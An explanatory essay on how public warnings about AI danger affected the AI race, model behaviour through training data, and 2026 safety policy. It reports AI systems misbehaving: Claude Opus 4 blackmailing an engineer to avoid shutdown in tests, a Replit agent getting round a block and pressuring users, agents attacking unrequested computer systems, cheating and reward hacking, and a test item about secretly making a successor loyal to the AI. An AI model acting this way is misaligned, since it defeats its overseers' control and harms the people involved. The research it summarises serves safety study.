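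In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

The remark was partly a tease, and Altman had an obvious reason to enjoy crediting a critic with OpenAI's success. The remark also doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky's warnings from his earlier enthusiasm. As Arc recounts, he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence, and only later decided that it would threaten humanity. People who became interested in AI through his work might have been drawn more by the promise than the danger.

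These statements still document a real harm from warnings, because some capable people heard that AI could be catastrophic and decided to build it themselves. They don't show how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017 and had built chatbots before ChatGPT came out, so somebody would probably have released a similar product eventually. There is no way to know whether that would have taken another year or several.

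### From rival companies to rival countries

Governments that expect a fast takeoff have a particular reason to race. The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a few months matters, and the leading country's government may hope to make its lead permanent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, and that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He therefore wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China. He argued that a lead of one or two years would also be safer than a lead of one or two months, because it would give the leading country time to slow down at the most dangerous moment.

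Amodei used part of the same reasoning in January 2025 to argue for restricting China's access to chips. He wrote that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can eventually help make better AI. Two months earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence.

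People who warn about AI have used fast takeoff to argue for a national race, but it is less clear that warnings of extinction have moved governments in that direction. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus suggests that talk of world-changing AI explains, "perhaps in part", why the Pentagon treated Anthropic so aggressively. His caution seems right, since armed forces have plenty of reasons to want a useful technology even without warnings that it could kill everyone.

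Whether a warning speeds the race depends largely on its content. The claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world is a reason to hurry, but the claim that nobody knows how to control superintelligence is a reason for every country to stop, because even the country that built it first would lose. Coxon gave the second kind of warning. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* quotes him telling Fox News that an arms race would be disastrous and that countries had no choice but to cooperate.

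The first political reactions in Washington also leaned towards restraint. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Senator Chris Murphy condemned a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a kill switch. But these were individual politicians, and a government can support safety rules while paying for a race.

A race would do the most harm if the best chance to prevent a catastrophe comes before anyone builds superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the common argument that people could always step in later, for example by switching the system off or keeping it away from weapons, because a superintelligent system could probably persuade or outwit the people in charge. That leaves the option the psychologist Steven Pinker recommends for a doomsday computer, "don't build one", which is hard to choose when a rival seems close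 to building superintelligence.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

A warning from an AI company could be true even if every such warning were a sales pitch. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, points out that the wolf in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" does exist. Phillips accepts that Silicon Valley has oversold other technologies and that many predicted disasters never came, but concludes that people should look harder at the evidence each time.

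A commercial motive makes a warning less informative. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and that a company would warn you 90 percent of the time if AI were that dangerous, but also 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. The company's warning should raise your estimate only to about 14 percent. If an independent scientist would also warn you 90 percent of the time when the danger was real, but only 10 percent of the time when it wasn't, the scientist's warning alone should raise your estimate to 50 percent. The company's warning is weak evidence of danger, but it is no reason to lower your estimate below 10 percent.

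The same caution applies to people on the other side. Swoboda and colleagues quote sceptics including Nick Clegg, who was then in charge of global affairs at Meta. Strict AI rules could cost Meta a great deal. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the analysis, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. We can't tell from their jobs whether Clegg's doubts or Uuk's arguments are correct.

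## Can writing about dangerous AI make AI systems misbehave?

Text about dangerous AI can make a language model more likely to choose harmful actions, at least in small experiments. The effect on larger models is much less clear, and developers can counter it more easily than the public can stop discussing the danger. Researchers call the problem self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

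During pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Predicting the next line of a story about a robot requires some idea of how robots in stories behave. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that describes itself as an AI. If AIs in the training text usually lie or seize power, the model may have learned that AIs act this way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related theory, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training then brings out one of them as the assistant. On that theory, the assistant could pick up traits from a fictional villain.

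### Turner's warning and the first reply

In March 2025, Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He also feared that such text could help a model get around its developer's security measures.

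There was already some evidence that a model can behave like an AI described in its training data. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers trained on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

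In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained one model on invented documents about Claude constantly cheating on tasks, and another on documents about Claude never cheating. The first model cheated more on a difficult task. Turner also cited an analysis that linked a model's resistance to being shut down to a passage about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A commenter replied that another influential passage suggested the model could learn about self-preservation without stories about AI.

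Critics had told the AI Futures Project that scenarios like its own *AI 2027* might cause the behavior they describe, so it had a particular interest in the question. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training influences a model far more than pretraining does. Claude was trained on plenty of text about the Terminator but doesn't behave like him. It does seem to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about.

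Post-training can also produce bad behavior independently of fiction. The reply cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that kept trying to edit a file after its users told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change themselves. It seems to have been pursuing its assigned task, as training on hard problems encourages models to do.

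The AI Futures Project also points out that Anthropic's experiment used a high concentration of documents, and that simple post-training on the model's behavior removed most of the extra cheating. This was a good objection to the evidence available at the time. But post-training can't cover every situation, so a model might still act on what it learned in pretraining when a situation is unfamiliar.

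### Four models with different reading

In January 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, published the first controlled study of the problem. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The main difference was what the training text contained about AI:

- **Ordinary text.** This model got a standard collection of web pages and other documents.
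- **Filtered text.** A list of blocked terms removed most discussion of AI, including stories about characters such as HAL. It flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data, which other text then replaced.
- **Added text about AI misbehaving.** This made up about 1 percent of the training data.
- **Added text about AI behaving well.** This also made up about 1 percent.

AI models wrote the added documents in the style of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories. Each document described an AI facing a difficult choice and explained why the AI picked one option over the other.

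Tice and colleagues scored the models using 4,174 questions about situations in which an AI could gain something by misbehaving. Each question offered one good and one bad action. In one question based on *AI 2027*, an AI is asked to design its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment score is how often a model picks the bad action.

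The added documents covered 2,671 of these situations, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that got the added text only at the end. The table shows the scores before post-training.

| Training text | Bad choices, matching documents | Bad choices, no matching documents |
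|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| AI misbehaving, added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| AI misbehaving, added in the last tenth or so | 67% | 60% |
| AI misbehaving, added in a short final stage | 74% | 68% |
| AI behaving well, added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| AI behaving well, added in a short final stage | 1% | 1% |

Adding text about good behavior had a far larger effect than adding the same amount about bad behavior. When the researchers spread the text about bad behavior throughout training, the score rose by only 6 points on the questions with matching documents and didn't rise on the others.

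The baseline of 45 percent is also less alarming than it seems, because a model that chose at random would score 50 percent. So would one that always chose the first option, since the researchers showed each question in both orders. The ordinary model strongly favored one position, so some of its bad choices may reflect a small model's difficulty with such questions, as may some of the rise to 51 percent. The scores of 67 and 74 percent are harder to explain this way, and they show that concentrated text about misbehavior can push a model well past chance.

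The filtered model is the best evidence of how existing writing affects models, because its score fell by 14 points without any invented documents. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, so the study can't separate the effect of warnings from that of films, news or advertisements.

### How much survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included examples of safe behavior. A large difference remained afterward. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with added text about good behavior.

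The harm from bad examples was less persistent. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout its training did better than the ordinary one. Seeing more bad behavior may have made that behavior easier for post-training to correct. This result seems sensitive to details, because in an earlier version of the experiment with far fewer added documents, the same kind of model did worse than the ordinary one after post-training. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm did last.

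These scores measure which answer a model gives when it is told it is an AI and offered two options. They don't measure whether it would carry out a deception over several days, notice an opportunity nobody had pointed out, or behave differently when it thought nobody was watching. The models were too weak for realistic tests of these behaviors. Their post-training also left out the long practice on math and coding problems that leading companies now give their models.

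Another limitation is that the added documents closely resembled the test. The improvement carried over to the textbook questions, but Claude wrote both sets in the same format. When the researchers added general fiction about kind AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the models improved much less. Some of the fall from 45 to 9 percent may therefore have come from the models having seen the right answers to very similar questions.

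### What happened with larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported in March 2026 a test of the same idea on a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers, led by Tomek Korbak, trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on reasoning, mathematics and coding, but left out safety training because it might have hidden the documents' effect.

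On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the smaller models. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did best. When the copies worked as agents, the three showed no clear overall difference.

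OpenAI suggests that training on text about misbehavior may help a model recognize it, making it more efficient to correct in later training. If so, warnings about AI could sometimes help. The results are preliminary and come from one model, but they are evidence against the idea that a model simply copies the AI behavior described in its training text.

Anthropic gave more weight to pretraining when it investigated why its older models sometimes resorted to blackmail. In one fictional test scenario, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96 percent of trials.

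Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that safety training had left a gap because it consisted mostly of conversations, while the test had the model act through email. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI that it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character.

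Researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In other experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through further training. These results are the strongest evidence that training on text about AI affects how a fairly capable model acts.

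The fact that good stories reduced blackmail doesn't show that bad stories caused it, because good stories could help whatever the original cause was. A better test would be to retrain the model without the bad stories. The reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues quote from a blackmailing model also doesn't depend on a fictional villain. The test had given the model the goal of serving American interests, and the model reasoned that being shut down would prevent it from doing so.

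Anthropic's public explanation was firmer, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk responded, "So it was Yud's fault?" (meaning Yudkowsky), and added, "Maybe me too." Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming humanity at large for Claude's behavior. That is a fair criticism of the short statement but a less fair one of the research, which identifies a gap in the company's own training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that its newer models never resort to blackmail in this test.

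### A few later examples can outweigh a library

The findings from OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to reconcile if early training documents affect a model mainly on questions that later training leaves open. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they were trained on first.

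*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this effect is in models of up to 110 billion parameters. It used documents about an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some documents described clerks who followed a charter of fair rules, and others described clerks who always hired the cheapest crew. The largest model was trained on 190 million tokens of one kind of document or the other, and then on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches gave the same answer.

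The researchers then tested both versions on assignments in which the two approaches conflicted. The version trained on documents about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the version trained on documents about saving money chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. The practice had been consistent with both approaches, so the documents determined which one each version usually followed.

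But when 164 of the practice assignments, or 2 percent, clearly favored the cheapest crew, the first version followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. Its answers about the charter were still as approving as before. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that post-training matters more, but it also means that the effect of good documents is easy to undo. A developer that relied on them could be misled by a model that gave the right answers but acted differently.

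Developers can't give a far more capable AI examples of every situation it might face. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's worry that self-fulfilling misalignment could become much worse once models classify themselves as superhuman, because people have written far more negatively about superhuman AI than about ordinary assistants. None of these experiments can rule that out, and this version of the problem would matter most during a takeoff.

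### Should people write less about it?

After Daniel Kokotajlo asked for a disclaimer, Turner added one headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He wrote that people who are pessimistic about AI should keep sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would have too small an effect to make a difference anyway.

The study's figures support the second point. The text about AI misbehaving that was spread throughout training came to about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to more than 400,000 essays of 10,000 words (about 13,000 tokens) each. All of that text raised the score by 6 points at most. Leading companies train on far more text than the study did, so a single essay would matter even less. Persuading a few hundred writers to keep quiet would achieve almost nothing, and the old films and novels would still be available as training data.

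Silence would do much more harm. Researchers couldn't openly compare evidence of danger, and voters and legislators would hear less about a risk to their own lives. Developers would also be less likely to learn that their training data might be a problem.

Developers can filter some writing about dangerous AI out of training data while people keep writing it. In Tice and colleagues' study, filtering barely reduced the model's average score on general ability tests, from 49 to 48 percent. But a model that knew nothing about deceptive AI would be little help to researchers trying to detect it or officials trying to understand the risk. Filters can also miss harmful material that looks innocent. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favorite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model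 began identifying as him.

Narrow filtering makes more sense. Transformer reports that Alek Westover of Redwood Research thinks developers should remove detailed discussions of the measures they use to catch misbehaving models from training data. An AI that had to work out for itself how to evade those measures would be more likely to make a mistake that people noticed.

In the controlled study, adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and developers could add them late in training. Adding half a billion tokens, less than a thousandth of all the training text, reduced bad choices to 1 percent before post-training, and the rate was about 15 percent afterward. The added text also lowered average scores on the ability tests by 2 to 4 points, which might concern a company competing for customers.

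It also doesn't protect against everything. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating to get a better score, as something a well-behaved AI could do to help its developers find flaws. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to cheat from also misbehaving in other ways, but they failed to do so.

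Developers can also label the text instead of removing it. A model could train on stories marked "good" or "bad" and learn to act only like the AIs in the good ones, while still knowing what the others did. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a system that combines such labels with filtering and with safer rewritings of harmful documents. Somebody still has to decide which stories are bad, though, and a realistic account of an AI deceiving its developers might help a model prevent such deception.

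Authors can mark their own work for exclusion, for example with instructions telling AI companies' web crawlers not to collect it. This takes little effort, but it works only if the companies comply, and it doesn't cover copies, quotations or news reports on other sites.

Marking is most useful for material about a particular model. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, probably because it had trained on transcripts from that research. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behavior. Researchers who publish thousands of transcripts of a named model misbehaving could reasonably mark them, and developers could then easily exclude them from training data. A public warning about AI in general has much less influence on any one model.

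Most of the responsibility falls on developers, because they can change what goes into the next model, while authors can't withdraw a debate that other people have already copied and quoted. But the public debate still does harm if developers ignore the problem, and a company in a hurry might skip a precaution that lowers its models' scores by a few points.

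## What have warnings done for safety research and regulation?

Public warnings helped turn AI safety into a research field, and some of the funding can be traced. Their effect on the law is harder to determine. In 2026 the American government tightened its control over AI models months before the year's most famous warning, and some of the regulation that followed the warnings of 2023 didn't last.

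### From a book to a field

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Within weeks, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Few academics had ever received a grant for AI safety research when Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for it in January 2015. That July, the institute announced grants totaling about $7 million for 37 research teams.

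New institutes followed. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for a centre at Cambridge to study the future of intelligence, led by Huw Price, who had written about the danger from AI in the *New York Times*. The next year Stuart Russell started a centre at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became the field's largest funder.

Some interest in safety would have come without the book, because AI was already advancing. Neural networks had begun to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. But a company that wanted better image recognition had no reason to pay 37 university teams to study how to control superintelligence. Without the warnings, that funding would probably have come several years later.

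In posts on LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated how many people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and again in 2025.

| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

Policy work grew fastest, which is what one would expect if the 2023 letters had led politicians to seek advice. But ChatGPT would also have led them to seek it, and the later count may simply have found more organisations. The safety field nearly tripled in three years, but the industry grew much faster. On Tadepalli's figures, staff at the leading AI companies more than doubled every year. At that rate, their numbers would have grown about thirteenfold over the same three years.

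Funding rose too. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, nearly six times what the Future of Life Institute gave out in 2015.

Evidence about why people joined the field is patchier. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people who were working on long-term risks or seemed likely to, and some named the writing of Bostrom and Yudkowsky as an influence. Because the survey covered only such people, it can't show how many others heard the same warnings and dismissed the subject as silly.

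Some people entered the field for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls entering AI in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI would speed up medicine. He says he came to see the risks after he joined, and by 2016 he was working on them.

Amodei also describes how safety concerns can spread between companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This account flatters Anthropic, but it is plausible. If he is right, warnings can affect company policy without any law, by worrying the people companies want to hire. Amodei admits there is a tension, because the same recruits also make Anthropic better at building AI, and a leading company speeds up the whole field.

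### What lasted from 2023

The effect of the second wave of publicity is much harder to judge because it came after ChatGPT's release. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a month after the pause letter, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a safety summit about a week after the extinction statement. But ChatGPT was already one of the fastest-growing products in history, and any government would have been thinking about AI that spring even without the warnings.

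How Britain spent the money is better evidence of the warnings' influence than when it spent it. A government impressed only by ChatGPT might have set up a body for productivity or copyright. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and the United States announced a similar institute the same week. It's hard to see why they would have chosen that task if nobody had warned them about such dangers.

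President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) partly blamed the change of mood on some of those giving the warnings. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of "the least sensible voices" became the most prominent, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was bound to follow. He may be partly right, but Republicans complained in their 2024 platform that Biden's order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas,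 and a new president would quite likely have revoked his opponent's order however soberly people had talked about extinction.

California's experience was nearly the reverse. When Governor Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their report helped shape SB 53, a narrower law he signed in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Without the failed campaign for the first bill, there would probably have been no expert group or second bill, at least not so soon.

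Laws like these also led opponents to spend money on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposite side. The size of the fund suggests that its backers thought such laws could pass, but it also means that a legislator who acts on a warning may now face a well-funded opponent.

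### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) later put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike got when he resigned from OpenAI.

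Coxon's argument was more careful than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but didn't accuse either company of faking it. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

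The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, may have mattered more than the resignation. He put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Someone who has just resigned may be angry with a former employer, but Hubinger still worked there and said he thought the company was trying its best.

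On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a plan for slowing down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed its direction within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Musk's support was a surprise. He signed the pause letter in 2023 but had stayed out of the industry's other recent calls to slow down.

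The plan, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they make AI more capable. Some of this would need government help to be legal.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

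Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He thought American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, and he hoped to gain a year or two.

He also explained that he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a serious cyberattack. Studying them for signs of danger, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about research but a weaker one about policy. A country that had started in 2023 to write rules for outside evaluators, or to work out how rival companies could legally agree to slow down, would have had a three-year head start on both by the time Amodei asked for them.

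### What Chan and colleagues asked for

On 28 September, nearly three weeks after Coxon's posts, Chan and colleagues published their paper on intelligence explosions, the source of the 17-month example. Its unusual list of authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, alongside economists and philosophers.

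They made three groups of requests to governments. The first was to find out how much AI research AI systems are doing. Auditors would work inside the companies, which would have to report how quickly their models were improving, how they divided their research spending, and whether AI was making important research decisions.

The second group of proposals is meant to slow or steer an explosion in AI capabilities. Governments could set safety conditions for further development and limit how fast capabilities grow. They could require companies to run automated research on computers cut off from the internet, and prepare a way to shut down dangerous experiments. Countries could also develop ways to check one another's compliance before they need an agreement, so that none has to slow down simply trusting that the others will too.

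Finally, governments should have emergency plans for AI-driven cyberattacks, pandemics, mass job losses and loss of control. Citizens and the branches of government would also need ways to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

The paper turned a warning about speed into something officials could act on. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, covered its requests prominently and also reported its caveats, including the possibility that a shortage of compute or long training runs would prevent an intelligence explosion. Most warnings get worse coverage. Many news stories about Coxon mentioned the end of the decade but left out how uncertain that date was.

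### Promises and laws

The day after the paper came out, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had started calling AI in general "super intelligence", and that day he ordered federal agencies to use the term.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking they weren't asked to do. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees them all. The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

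The accord partly meets the first of Chan and colleagues' requests, since it calls for outside auditors, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord can't have been a response to their paper, which was one day old, so the ideas the two share were probably already popular in Washington and at the companies.

Outside access to the companies changed more. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would get employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Altman had promised to do the same, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. These promises went further than anything the accord spelled out, but the companies can withdraw them.

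In November Amodei outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Notably, the head of a leading AI company was proposing speed limits close to what Chan and colleagues had asked for. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had announced in September.

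### Would it have happened anyway?

Coxon's warning came just before the call to slow down, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused everything that followed. The table lists the main steps in order.

| 2026 | Step | Could the government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | AI developers agree to let a federal centre test models before release | No |
| June | Trump signs an order on reviewing frontier models before release | Mostly not |
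| June | Export controls take two Anthropic models off the market | Yes |
| August | White House shows companies a framework for evaluating models | No |
| **8 September** | **Coxon resigns** | |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his plan and promises to admit evaluators | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | No |
| November | Amodei outlines a law | Not unless Congress passes it |

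The strictest measure in the table came in June, three months before Coxon resigned. Fortune (2026) reports that the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on the models' security before allowing them back.

Trump's June order also counts against the view that warnings drive regulation. Trump disliked warnings about AI but came round to reviewing it, probably because models such as Mythos were so good at breaking into computers. PPC Land, a news site, compares the order's logic to that of the safety review Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. The order gives the government 30 days to look at a powerful model, down from 90 in a draft that met opposition from industry. The consultancy EY notes that several developers had already agreed in May to give the government early access.

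The system still had gaps. When the White House kept its August framework secret, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country couldn't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Coxon's posts didn't lead to binding rules, since the accord was voluntary too.

Amodei doesn't credit Coxon either. He says two things changed his mind: AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Coxon may still have influenced him, since people don't always know or admit what changed their minds, and paddo quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more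 than he disagreed. But a plan that included a commitment to outside evaluators probably took more than four days to prepare.

Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But Axios had already reported his push for a ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the resignation. Coxon may have had more influence on other politicians, who acted later. Berkowitz describes legislators begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, but also points out that the midterm elections were 51 days away and data centres were unpopular.

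Coxon probably affected the timing and the mood more than the content. He made it easier for four rival executives to say the same thing on the same day, and harder for politicians to stay silent. The hacking incidents gave them something specific to act on. A warning may work best just after an incident that makes it believable. That is discouraging if takeoff is fast, because there may be only one or two such incidents before it is too late to act.

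### The backlash

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks a decade of warnings has made things worse. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to Coxon's television appearance. Marcus accepts that many people at AI companies believe what Coxon said about extinction. He objects that they have little expertise in how the world works outside AI, and that nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligence that wanted people dead would manage to kill everyone.

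Marcus's main charge is that warnings have made the leading companies richer and more powerful, while safety research has produced no working solution to the central problem. The first claim depends on alarm attracting investors, and there is little evidence that it does. The second describes the field fairly, as Hubinger admitted. Marcus guesses that people worried about extinction have raised close to a billion dollars. Even if he's right, Anthropic raised thirty times as much in one round in February 2026, so it isn't surprising that safety research has lagged behind.

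His argument would be stronger if it started with what safety researchers did produce. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training models from human feedback, partly as a step towards controlling more powerful AI. OpenAI later used it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. The method made AI better behaved and much easier to sell. If the warnings led to the funding for this research, they deserve some of the credit and blame for both effects.

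Steven Pinker wants to separate AI safety from predictions of AI doom. Writing in late November, Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and notes that 2027 is only about six weeks away. He had been sceptical of such stories since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that engineers develop AI step by step, test it and adjust it for safety, like any other technology. On that view, people can work hard on making AI safe without believing that it is likely to exterminate them.

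That distinction is useful, and a lot of good safety work doesn't depend on a view about extinction. Testing whether a coding agent will break into the wrong computer is worthwhile even if the worst result is an expensive lawsuit. But Pinker's older argument assumes there will be time to test and adjust, which a fast takeoff might not allow. His disagreement with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is therefore partly about takeoff speed. Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, and Pinker refused because he considers debates a poor way to find the truth.

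Other critics attacked the people giving the warnings. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. That may be true of employees' views on the chance of extinction, since they mix mostly with people who share their assumptions. But they know more than anyone outside about unreleased models and what their colleagues say in private. Marcus, who is critical of the argument behind the warnings, thinks Coxon is a good witness on what AI researchers believe.

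Some of the attacks on Coxon were false or unsupported. Marcus describes lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and posts that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Tenbarge (*I don't believe AI will kill us all*, 2026) repeated a report that he had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. Even if that is right, it leaves out his more than two years at OpenAI, where he could have seen the same things.

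Tenbarge's better point is about how warnings affect their audience. After she shared a sceptical reply to Coxon, she received a large number of messages from anxious people. This is anecdotal, but a warning seen 100 million times will reach a great many people who can do nothing about it except worry.

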